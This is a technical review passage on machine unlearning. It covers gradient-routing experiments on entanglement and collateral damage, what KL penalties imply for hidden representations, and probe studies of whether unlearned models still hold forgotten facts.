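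To measure how much of the forget domain leaks into the shared weights, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain and 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after they deleted the reserved weights, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

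On Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain, SGTM gave a higher biology loss than two kinds of data filtering at any given loss on other topics. It needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. After SGTM, fine-tuning on biology took 350 steps to bring the biology loss back to that of an unfiltered model, compared with 50 steps after RMU. It also took 350 steps after strict filtering, which left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology.

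Some knowledge still overlaps, since much of what someone needs to know to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may necessarily harm another that depends on it, and they claim only that routing plausibly gives a better trade-off.

### The controlled experiment

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to test whether entanglement makes ordinary unlearning harder. Their six Wikipedia models, with 254 million parameters each, keep their reserved weights, because deleting them would remove knowledge without testing this. The models used SGTM for none of their training steps, or for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. They applied SGTM in one block at the end because even small amounts scattered through training would have separated the domains substantially, through absorption.

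Biology articles, about 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget domain. Medicine, chemistry and earth science formed an adjacent domain, and the remaining articles were the retain domain. Biology moved further from the other two domains as the share of SGTM steps grew, as measured by the variance entanglement score, maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% SGTM steps, so the six models are closer to two groups than to an evenly spaced series. The retain and adjacent domains, which SGTM had treated alike, also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as far.

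The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- **Weighted gradient ascent** combines ascent on biology with ordinary training on retained text. It multiplies each biology token's loss by $q^{0.1}$, where $q$ is the token's current probability. The factor is 0.99 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.5 at 0.001, so the push weakens somewhat on tokens that the model has already forgotten.
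- **Weight-divergence regularisation** trains on retained text while pushing the weights as a whole away from their original values. Its loss contains no forget text.
- **RMU** acts on hidden vectors in the middle of the network.

They ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds per setting, and compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4 nats. A rise of that size means the typical probability of the correct next token has fallen by about a third.

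At that point, retained loss had risen roughly four times less in the most disentangled models than in the model trained without SGTM, under both weighted gradient ascent and RMU. Under weight-divergence regularisation the increase was only 1.3 times smaller, and the standard errors overlapped. The effect may be weaker there because the method has no forget term. It never computes a gradient on biology text, so it can't make much direct use of where the model stores biology knowledge. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, and the model with 20% SGTM did about as well under it as the most disentangled models, contrary to the expected order.

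Adjacent topics should be the harder test, because they are closest to biology and no method trained on them. Weighted gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage in the disentangled models. Weight-divergence regularisation gave the expected order, but with overlapping errors, and RMU gave no clear order.

This is the best evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage, because only the model changed while the data and unlearning algorithms stayed the same. But SGTM may change other things about a model besides entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it gathers biology into a few reserved weights, and gradient ascent may do less damage simply because its largest gradients fall there. Wybitul and colleagues count shared parameters as part of entanglement, so by their definition this would still be an effect of entanglement. But the result would then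 be weaker evidence for the narrower claim that overlap between hidden vectors causes the damage, even though the three measures compare those vectors.

The experiment is also limited because the models are tiny by current standards, only one was trained at each level of SGTM, and the only outcome measured is loss on Wikipedia text. The models also had different losses before unlearning, so a rise of 0.4 nats may not leave the same amount of biology knowledge in each.

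### What this implies for a KL penalty

None of the three methods uses a KL penalty. What the experiment implies for one has to be inferred, and the quadratic approximation to the penalty gives a definite prediction. With $g$ for the gradient of the forget loss and $F$ for the Fisher matrix on retained text, the smallest KL on retained text at which the forget loss can rise by $\Delta$ is

$$\kappa=\frac{\Delta^2}{2\,g^{\top}F^{-1}g}.$$

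In the same two-weight model, with $g=(1,1)$ and a rise of 0.4, the KL divergence on retained text is 0.16 nats if that text depends equally on both weights, with $F=\mathrm{diag}(4,\,4)$. If the text depends much less on the second weight, with $F=\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.25)$, the divergence is 0.019 nats, or 8.5 times less. Plain ascent also gives 0.16 nats in the first case, but 0.085 in the second, which is only 1.9 times less.

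So a KL penalty should do less damage in a disentangled model. It may also benefit more from the separation than plain ascent does, because it can shift updates into the directions that training has left free. But the approximation holds only for small changes, and a rise of 0.4 nats may be too large for it. Weighted gradient ascent comes closest of the three methods to a real test of the prediction, because its ordinary training loss on retained text should have nearly the same curvature as the KL penalty when the model already predicts that text well.

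Some evidence also comes from SCRUB, which does use KL divergence. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) compared models before and after grokking, a late jump in test accuracy that can follow a long period of overfitting. After the jump, the gradients on forget and retain data were less aligned. When a simple image classifier had to forget 15% of the images in two classes, SCRUB left 25.1% accuracy on those images if applied before grokking and 3.7% if applied after. Test accuracy was also higher with the grokked model.

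That agrees only loosely with the prediction, because grokking changes much more than gradient alignment. In one of the two types of network, test accuracy rose from 73.7% before grokking to 80.7% after it, without any unlearning. The low accuracy on forgotten images is also a doubtful success, since a retrained model would have seen the other 85% of each class and would probably recognise many of the forgotten images. Liang and Li present grokking as a way to study which properties help unlearning, not as a procedure to follow, because it took five to six times as much training.

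### How the training data is written

In 2024, before anyone had varied the model, Zhao and colleagues varied the forget set in experiments on image classifiers. They sorted the training images by distance from the average hidden vector and drew each forget set of 3,000 images from a different part of the list, which gave them sets with low, medium and high overlap. They scored each method by taking one minus the gap in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on each of the forget, retain and test sets, then multiplying the three results. Gaps of 10, 5 and 5 percentage points give a score of about 0.81.

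Every method scored worse at high overlap than at low overlap. Methods that train the model to give forgotten images a wrong label did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a confident wrong label on one image carries over to its close neighbours, some of which belong to the retain set. Their experiment established the link between overlap and difficulty, but images in different parts of the list may also differ in other ways, such as how typical they are. Wybitul and colleagues aimed to address this by changing the model instead.

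A developer usually can't choose the forget set, but may be able to choose how the training text presents the facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) tested whether the presentation affects unlearning. They fine-tuned models on the same 862 facts about 100 invented people, arranged in different ways, and then tried to remove 100 of the facts. One arrangement gave each fact its own short text. Another blended all the facts about a person into a paragraph, with wording such as "born in 1956 in Maryland, works as an airline pilot". A third kept the paragraph but gave each fact its own sentence.

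They measured the area under the curve that plots knowledge meant to be kept against knowledge meant to be forgotten during unlearning, each scaled to its starting value. An area of 0.5 means the two decline at the same rate, so unlearning isn't selective. The table gives the results for gradient ascent.

| Training text and target | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate texts, single facts | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
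| Blended paragraphs, single facts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| One sentence per fact, single facts | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Blended paragraphs, everything about a person | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Training on facts blended into a paragraph removed most or all of the selectivity of unlearning, and training on separate sentences restored a good part of it. When ascent had lowered Llama's average probability for the forgotten facts to 0.1, the probability for retained facts was 0.11 after training on blended paragraphs and 0.19 after training on separate sentences. Even with separate sentences, the model lost much of the knowledge it was meant to retain.

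Repetition also mattered. For Llama, training on three paraphrases of each forget fact and one version of each retained fact lowered the area from 0.62 to 0.56. For Gemma, paraphrasing only the retained facts raised it from 0.57 to 0.69. Paraphrasing everything helped on balance. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more structured way.

They did not measure hidden vectors, so their claim that entangled text leads to entangled representations is a hypothesis. They also tested no method with a KL penalty. The closest method they tested was gradient difference, which showed the same pattern on Llama, with areas of 0.64 for separate texts, 0.56 for blended paragraphs and 0.62 for separate sentences. The models learned all of these facts through fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to knowledge from pretraining.

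### Trained models and unknown requests

The obvious practical objection is that developers have already trained the models they deploy, and they don't know what people will ask them to remove. Wu and colleagues give the example of celebrities, some of whom may want a model to forget the family details on their Wikipedia pages while others would rather keep them. A developer who did know the target in advance could just leave it out of the training data.

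For hazardous knowledge, a developer knows the domains in advance, even if not the individual documents, and may want to keep the knowledge for trusted users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small removable module to each layer for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run gave them five versions of a model that would otherwise have needed five runs on filtered data. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a domain's modules closely matched filtering that domain out of the training data, and the effect on the removed domain grew with model size. This partly answers the concern that routing works only in very small models. It does not show that the fourfold saving of Wybitul and colleagues would hold at that size, because Roland and colleagues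 deleted modules instead of applying an ordinary unlearning method to the whole network.

In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for an image generator, which they trained with a detachable branch for restricted content such as weapons and copyrighted characters. With the branch removed, the model produced the restricted content 1.6% of the time when prompted for it, compared with 29.1% for a model trained normally on the same data. They describe the approach as a complement to unlearning, which developers still need for anything they decide to restrict after training.

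Personal data is harder to handle, because a removal request might concern any of millions of documents. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, therefore make every source removable from the start. Each layer of their one-billion-parameter model has 500 shared feed-forward units and a pool of 8,000 others. Each of about six million Wikipedia articles activates its own fixed, pseudo-random set of 100 units from the pool. Two articles share only 1.25 of these units on average, so a fact found in one article meets little interference in that article's set and tends to be stored there, while facts found in many articles tend to be stored in the shared units. To forget an article, the developer stops using its set.

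When the researchers did this, the model mostly lost the facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. It even kept facts that the retrained model could infer without it. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, applied to an article in the usual way, damaged the article's unique facts and related knowledge from other articles at similar rates.

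This handles unknown requests well, but it removes data by source. If a private fact appears in twenty articles, removing one should leave the fact in place, just as retraining without that article would. Someone who wants the fact gone still has to find every copy. The method also needs a way to choose which article's units to activate for a given question. In the main tests, the researchers supplied the correct article, or the most similar other one when they wanted the model to forget. *Models Designed to Forget* takes a related approach, storing details of individual training examples in an external memory. The developer can delete entries from this memory, but it grows with the dataset.

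None of these designs helps with a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way. Still, the overlap in such a model is probably not completely settled. In Tang and Khanna's two-stage experiment, separating a trained model's representations first made the later forgetting a little better. The results of Wybitul and colleagues also suggest that overlap can be reduced later, since their model that trained normally for the first 40% of its steps still ended up in the disentangled group. However, it needed SGTM for the other 60%, which for a large model would take more than half the compute of a full training run.

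## Does a small KL divergence constrain internal representations?

If separating a model's representations makes forgetting more selective, then the effect of a KL penalty on those representations matters. The penalty compares only outputs, so its effect on the hidden vectors depends on how tightly the outputs determine them. In the middle layers of a network, the outputs may hardly determine the hidden vectors.

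### A gate that hides a fact

Suppose a model answers one question about authors, whether they write novels or poetry. At some middle layer its hidden state has two coordinates. The topic coordinate $t$ is 1 for retained authors and −1 for forgotten ones, and the fact coordinate $f$ is 1 for novelists and −1 for poets. The next layer computes

$$a=\max(0,\,c+f),\qquad b=\max(0,\,c-f),$$

and the logit for "novels" exceeds the logit for "poetry" by $2(a-b)$. In the reference model $c$ is always 1. The difference between the logits is then $4f$, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.982.

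If unlearning replaces $c=1$ with $c=t$, nothing changes for retained authors, because their $t$ is 1. For forgotten authors, $c$ becomes −1, so $a$ and $b$ are both zero and each answer gets a probability of 0.5. The replacement acts as a gate that blocks the fact whenever the topic is a forgotten author.

| Author | Hidden state $(t, f)$ | P("novels") before | P("novels") after | KL(reference ‖ new) |
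| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retained novelist | (1, 1) | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0 |
| Forgotten novelist | (−1, 1) | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.603 |
| Forgotten poet | (−1, −1) | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.603 |

The KL divergence on the retain set is exactly zero, and the answers about forgotten authors are guesses. But a probe at this layer, a small model trained to read information from hidden vectors, would be right about every author, because $f$ is still present. Setting $c$ back to 1 would also restore the fact for all the forgotten authors.

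Training could reach this point gradually, with $s$ rising from 0 to 1 in $c=1-s+st$. For retained authors, $c$ stays at 1, so the penalty is zero throughout. For a forgotten author, the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.982 to 0.881 at $s=0.5$ and to 0.5 at $s=1$.

Another unlearned model might keep $c=1$ and set $f$ to zero for the forgotten authors. It gives the same outputs as the gated model on every input, but the fact is gone from this layer, so a probe there does no better than chance. No comparison of outputs, including KL divergence, can distinguish these two models.

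The example is made up, and a real network may never learn such a gate, but a network's hidden representations can change without changing its outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out fully for linear networks with two layers of weights. Such a network turns an input $x$ into the hidden vector $W_1x$ and the output $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged but changes the hidden vector to $QW_1x$. In one demonstration, they chose weights that arranged the hidden vectors of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task as well as possible.

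Some extra requirements reduce this freedom. If the sum of the squared weights must be as small as possible, the training data determine how similar the hidden vectors are to one another. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights also constrains the hidden vectors, but requiring robustness to noise in the inputs or low error on new data does not. Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks. Ordinary training often penalises large weights, so real networks probably have less freedom than the network in the elephant example.

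### What exactly equal outputs imply

In the gated model, the next layer's vector $(a,b)$ is $(0,0)$ for every forgotten author, so a probe of that layer would find nothing. The outputs constrain the last layer much more tightly than earlier layers, and a theorem quantifies the constraint on the last layer.

Let $h(x)$ be the last-layer vector for a text $x$, as the output layer receives it, and let $v_y$ be the vector of output weights for token $y$ (its unembedding). The model's probabilities are

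$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(h(x)\cdot v_y\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(h(x)\cdot v_k\big)} .$$

The denominator cancels when one probability is divided by another, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y'\mid x)}=(v_y-v_{y'})\cdot h(x).$$

Suppose that $h(x)$ has $M$ entries. Choose $M$ pairs of tokens whose differences $v_y-v_{y'}$ are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix $V$. Then $V^{\top}h(x)$ is a list of $M$ log-ratios of probabilities. If a second model, with $V'$ and $h'$, has exactly the same output distributions, its log-ratios are the same too, so

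$$V^{\top}h(x)=V'^{\top}h'(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad h(x)=A\,h'(x),\qquad A=(V^{\top})^{-1}V'^{\top}.$$

The matrix $A$ is the same for every text. Two models with identical outputs therefore have last-layer vectors that differ only by an invertible linear map. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves this linear identifiability theorem for a broad family of models that includes GPT-style language models.

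The theorem needs a diversity condition: the unembedding differences and the hidden vectors must each span all $M$ dimensions. This takes at least $M+1$ tokens, and the Wikipedia models of Wybitul and colleagues have 50,257 for $M=1024$. If the condition fails, part of the last layer may have no effect on the outputs. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that models with equal outputs then have to agree, up to a linear map, only on the part of the hidden vector that affects the probabilities. For example, if the hidden vectors have three dimensions and all the unembedding differences lie in a plane, the component perpendicular to that plane can hold anything, including a fact the model was trained to forget.

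Roeder and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences using canonical correlation, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors correlate as strongly as possible. The mean correlation is 1 if one set is a linear transformation of the other and 0 if the two are unrelated. By this measure, the last layers of the four models were much more alike than three earlier layers were. This suggests that outputs constrain the last layer more than the layers before it, though it isn't a test of the theorem itself because the models' outputs are not equal.

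The theorem gives some support to the view that matching outputs is enough for unlearning. If an unlearned model matched a retrained one exactly on every prompt, linear probes could recover the same facts from the last layer of both models, because a probe's weights can absorb the map $A$.

The theorem implies much less about entanglement, because a linear map can change the distances between vectors. In the gated model, dividing $t$ by ten and multiplying the weight applied to it by ten changes no output. But this rescaling brings the retained and forgotten authors ten times closer together along the topic coordinate, and raises the variance entanglement score for the four kinds of author from 2 to 200. Two models can therefore give identical outputs on every prompt and have different entanglement scores.

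A KL penalty applies only to retained text, but the proof works on one text at a time, so it still holds for retained text. Suppose that unlearning leaves the output layer frozen and the KL divergence on retained text is exactly zero. Then $V=V'$ and $A$ is the identity, so the last-layer vectors of retained text have not moved. The vectors of forget text can move wherever the shared weights allow, whether closer to the retained vectors or further from them, and the penalty is still zero.

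### Nearly equal outputs

In practice the divergence is small but not zero. One might expect the last-layer vectors to be nearly linear transformations of each other in that case, but Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that they need not be. For any positive bound on the KL divergence, however small, there are two models that stay within it and whose last-layer vectors no linear map can match. Their construction is easiest to picture for a classifier with two-dimensional vectors:

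1. Give every label an unembedding of the same length $\rho$, and space these unembeddings evenly around a circle.
2. Place the hidden vector of each input closer in angle to the unembedding of its own label than to any other. The inputs with a given label then form a cluster.
3. Make a second model by swapping some labels' positions on the circle. Each cluster moves with its label, so every input keeps the same angle to its own label's unembedding.
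4. Increase $\rho$ in both models and leave the hidden vectors where they are.

After the swap, a cluster may have different neighbours. The swaps can be chosen so that no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. But as $\rho$ grows, both models assign almost all their probability to the same label for every input. If a hidden vector of length 1 has cosine similarity 0.9 with its own label's unembedding and 0.5 with a neighbour's, the neighbour's probability is $e^{-0.4\rho}$ times that of the correct label, which is 0.30 times at $\rho=3$ and 0.0007 times at $\rho=18$. The models still differ in which wrong label is most likely, but the wrong labels have so little probability that this difference adds very little to the KL divergence.

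Nielsen and colleagues built such pairs and measured them. The last column gives a distance that they designed as an alternative to KL.

| Unembedding length $\rho$ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 1.3169 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 1.3178 |
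| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1.3175 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

The KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude while the hidden vectors remain as unrelated as they were at the start.

It also follows that two classifiers can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have dissimilar representations. To see whether something similar happens in ordinary training, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10, again with two-dimensional vectors. Some classes, such as cats and dogs, were neighbours in every run, but other neighbours changed. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one model, and between automobiles and horses in another. These two models had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

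The KL divergence between those two models was about 1.13 nats, which is too large for the pair to show that models with nearly equal outputs arrange their classes differently in practice. It shows only that equally good models can. The representations also had just two dimensions, which leaves so little room on the circle that some unrelated classes have to be neighbours. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the representations of large models may differ less than the theorem allows.

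However, the condition behind the construction is common in language models. At many positions in a text, only a few next tokens are plausible, and the tens of thousands of others have very little probability in total. Large changes to the last layer can then affect mostly tokens with almost no weight in the KL divergence.

### Distances that do bound dissimilarity

The log-likelihood variance distance in the table addresses this by comparing log-probabilities without weighting them by the probabilities themselves. For models $p$ and $q$ and a label $y$, its main term is

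$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\ln p(y\mid x)}{\psi_p(y)}-\frac{\ln q(y\mid x)}{\psi_q(y)}\right]} ,$$

where $\psi_p(y)$ is the standard deviation, across inputs, of the log-ratio between $y$ and a fixed comparison label. The full distance takes the largest of several such terms, over labels and over inputs. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, then a measure of representational dissimilarity that runs from 0 to 1 is at most $2M\varepsilon$. This guarantee is sound but very demanding. With $M=1024$ it says nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0005, and the CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for it to apply even with $M=2$.

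A simpler distance appears in the sequel, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026). Let $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ be the two models' logits, each shifted to have a mean of zero. The logit distance is

$$d_{\text{logit}}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2} .$$

Two pairs of distributions over three tokens show how logit distance differs from KL divergence. The uncertain pair is $(0.6,\,0.38,\,0.02)$ and $(0.6,\,0.02,\,0.38)$, and the confident pair is $(0.998,\,0.0019,\,0.0001)$ and $(0.998,\,0.0001,\,0.0019)$. In each pair, the second and third tokens swap probabilities that differ by a factor of 19, so the logit distance is 4.16 for both pairs. The KL divergence is 1.06 nats for the uncertain pair and 0.0053 nats for the confident pair, which is 200 times smaller.

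If the logit distance is small, the last-layer vectors have to be nearly linear transformations of each other. The bound on the mean canonical correlation is

$$m_{\text{CCA}}\ge 1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{M\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of one model's logits in the direction where they vary least, among the $M$ directions that its hidden vectors can produce. With $M=10$, $\mu=0.5$ and a squared distance of 1, the correlation is at least 0.8. A related bound covers concepts. If a linear probe can read a concept from one model, then a probe on the other can read it too, with an error that is at most a multiple of the squared logit distance. For unlearning, this would be a more useful guarantee than a small KL. A small enough logit distance from a retrained model, on forget prompts as well as others, would rule out a fact that a linear probe could read clearly from the last layer of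 the unlearned model alone.

KL can stand in for the logit distance only under a strong assumption. If no token ever has a probability below $\tau$ in either model, then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL} .$$

With 50,257 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most about 0.00002, because the probabilities must sum to one. The multiplier is then at least 23 million, so a KL divergence of 0.01 nats guarantees, at best, that the squared logit distance is below about 236,000. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is too weak to help in practice. They also prove that its dependence on $\tau$ cannot be improved, apart from logarithmic factors.

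For their distillation experiments, they trained students from scratch on a teacher's output distribution, using either KL or one of two forms of the logit distance as the loss. One dataset consists of synthetic bird images in 33 classes, and each image also has one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. The teacher learned both. The table shows how well the students predicted the class and how well a linear classifier could read the attribute from their last-layer vectors. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.03.

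| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained with KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The KL student performed best on the task itself but lost almost all of the attribute information. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, where the correlation was 0.52 for KL and about 0.77 for both forms of the logit distance. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that KL is the wrong loss where representational similarity matters.

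The experiments don't quite isolate the reason for the difference. On the bird images and a synthetic dataset, the students trained on logits ended up closer to the teacher even in KL than the students trained on KL did, so some of the difference may come from easier optimisation rather than from what a small KL permits. The experiments also didn't include language models. There, the logit distance would give the logits of improbable tokens as much weight as any others, so a student may copy noise from the teacher.

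It is unclear whether a developer should want this similarity in unlearning. On retained text, a logit-distance penalty would probably preserve more of the last layer than KL does, including features that can't be inferred from the most likely tokens. On forget text, however, unlearning is supposed to reduce similarity to the reference model. Logit distance also can't distinguish the gated model from the model with the fact erased, because the two have identical logits on every input.

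The bird experiment suggests that KL's weak constraint on internal representations could be useful. If a student trained from scratch learns mainly what its teacher's outputs express, distilling an unlearned model into a new network might not transfer facts that the model still stores but no longer expresses. Most unlearning methods, however, keep training the original network, which already contains those facts.

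### Small changes from shared weights

This shared starting point limits what the theorems imply. They concern pairs of models that may have nothing in common except their outputs, whereas an unlearned model is a slightly altered copy of its reference model. If the weights change little enough, the hidden vectors also change little, so the last layer can't be completely rearranged.

The freedom that Braun and colleagues describe may also go largely unused. Take the smallest possible version, a network with one weight per layer that computes $w_2w_1x$ and starts at $w_1=w_2=1$. Weights of 10 and 0.1 would give the same outputs with a hidden value ten times as large. But any loss that depends only on outputs depends only on the product $P=w_1w_2$, so gradient descent with very small steps follows

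$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=-L'(P)\,w_2,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=-L'(P)\,w_1 ,$$

where $t$ is now training time and $L'$ is the derivative of the loss. Both squared weights then change at the same rate, $-2L'(P)\,P$, and $w_1^2-w_2^2$ stays at zero. The network never drifts to 10 and 0.1, because the loss gives it no reason to. This holds for a forget loss combined with a KL penalty as much as for ordinary training. Large steps and the optimisers that people actually use break the rule to some extent, but the example shows how a change can leave the KL at zero and still be one that training would not make.

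KL's insensitivity to improbable tokens doesn't go away for small changes, however. If the output layer is frozen and unlearning moves the last-layer vector of a retained text by a small amount $\Delta$, the same Fisher approximation as before gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim p}\big[v_y\cdot\Delta\big],$$

with the variance taken over tokens drawn from the reference distribution. A move that raises the logit of one token by 0.1 costs about 0.001 nats if the token's probability is 0.3, and about 0.0000005 if it is 0.0001. The penalty therefore holds the vector firmly in directions that affect likely tokens and very loosely in the others. In earlier layers it can be looser still, since later layers may compensate for a change or, as in the gated model, ignore part of the vector for some inputs.

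If a lightly unlearned model keeps most of its original entanglement, then, the likely reason is that its weights have not moved far, and the low KL is not enough to explain it. Even the distance moved is an unreliable guide. RMU changes only three layers, yet its results suggest that forget representations can move a long way while behaviour on other material stays much the same. (RMU has no KL term, though, and its accuracy scores don't measure KL.)

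A KL penalty thus neither guarantees nor prevents disentanglement. Whether the representations separate depends on how much they overlap in the reference model, on the forget loss and on any term that acts directly on the hidden vectors. For example, Tang and Khanna's contrastive term greatly reduced the overlap when used with SimNPO, an output-level loss, with little effect on general test scores.

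## What can still be read from hidden states after unlearning

A model that answers retained questions exactly as it did before unlearning may still hold the targeted fact in its hidden vectors, or it may have lost the fact entirely. Researchers examine the vectors with a probe to find out which, and five studies from 2026 did this in different ways. Only two involve a KL term, and neither isolates the effect of the usual KL penalty on retained text.

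### How to train a probe and check it

To train a probe, a researcher freezes the model, runs labelled examples through it and saves each example's hidden vector $h$ from one layer. A linear probe for a yes-or-no label estimates the probability of "yes" as $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, and training changes only $w$ and $b$. If the probe is accurate on new examples, a linear rule can recover the label from that layer. If it is inaccurate, the information may be gone, or it may be recoverable only with a more flexible probe.

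The test has to use new examples because a probe can learn the answers from its own training data. Hidden vectors have so many entries that a probe can attach almost any label to a text it has trained on. If its training data include the question of where Hina Ameen was born, it can output "Karachi" even when the language model holds no information about her. Training a second probe on shuffled labels is a useful check. If the second probe does as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy is not evidence of what the model retains.

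Probe accuracy, even on new facts, does not prove residual knowledge. A probe may also be accurate on a model that never saw the forget set, because the answer may follow from the wording of the question or from other things the model knows. Probe accuracy should therefore be compared with that on a model retrained without the forget set.

### SCRUB and the retrained baseline

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made this comparison for image classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They had a small network forget all the aeroplanes, one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. One method they tested was SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced in 2023.

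SCRUB treats the original model as a frozen teacher and trains a copy of it, the student. With $p$ for the teacher's distribution and $q$ for the student's, the student minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[-\ln q(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{F}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term is the KL penalty on retained data, the second is cross-entropy on the same data, and the third rewards divergence from the teacher on the forget set. Training alternates between passes over the forget set, which increase that divergence, and passes over the retain set, which restore performance on retained data. On CIFAR-10, Yong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001 and $\gamma$ to 0.99. The KL penalty on retained images therefore had almost no weight, and the KL term on the forget set had far more influence on training.

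The probe is a new linear output layer, trained on all ten classes with the aeroplanes correctly labelled while the rest of each network stays frozen. The table compares SCRUB with SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, and POUR-P, which changes only the last hidden layer, using a projection.

| Model | Accuracy on aeroplanes (%) | Probe accuracy on aeroplanes (%) | Similarity to retrained models |
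| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | 0.580 |
| Retrained | 0 | 45.1 | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 46.0 | 0.517 |
| SSD | 0 | 70.2 | 0.603 |
| POUR-P | 0 | 83.4 | 0.627 |

The retrained network had no aeroplanes in its training data, yet the probe used features learned for other classes to identify 45% of aeroplanes, compared with 10% for guessing. SCRUB's 46% is only 0.9 points above the retrained network's result. By this test, SCRUB left about as much linearly readable information about aeroplanes as retraining did, while SSD and POUR-P left much more.

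The last column tells a different story. It gives the centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same images. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two networks' hidden vectors, shifted to have a mean of zero, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|\,\|YY^{\top}\|}.$$

The measure is 1 if all the pairwise similarities between images agree up to a common scale. Yong and colleagues retrained ten networks to see how much it varies by chance, and pairs scored between about 0.78 and 0.84 on the aeroplanes. SCRUB's network scored 0.517, so it was less similar to a retrained network than the network that had forgotten nothing was.

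They conclude that SCRUB has forgotten only in its outputs. That is too strong if it means that knowledge of aeroplanes remains, because a different arrangement of the vectors doesn't show that the information survived. POUR-P has the highest CKA of the three methods, and aeroplanes are also easier to read from its hidden states than from those of the other two. The probe is the more relevant measure of residual knowledge, and SCRUB does well on it.

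SCRUB did not do well everywhere, though. After unlearning, the model still classified 67.8% of the forgotten images correctly with a larger network on CIFAR-100, and 26.5% on TinyImageNet. In both runs $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the KL penalty had real weight, but Yong and colleagues ran the probe only on CIFAR-10. SCRUB's one favourable probe result is therefore very weak evidence about the penalty on retained data.

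### Decoders that write out the answer

A probe that chooses among a few labels may miss knowledge that a model could express in words. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a generative probe for each layer of an unlearned language model. Each probe is a copy of the model's output layer, attached to the hidden vectors of an earlier layer. They trained it to produce the correct answers on 80% of the forget set, then had it write answers to the remaining 20%.

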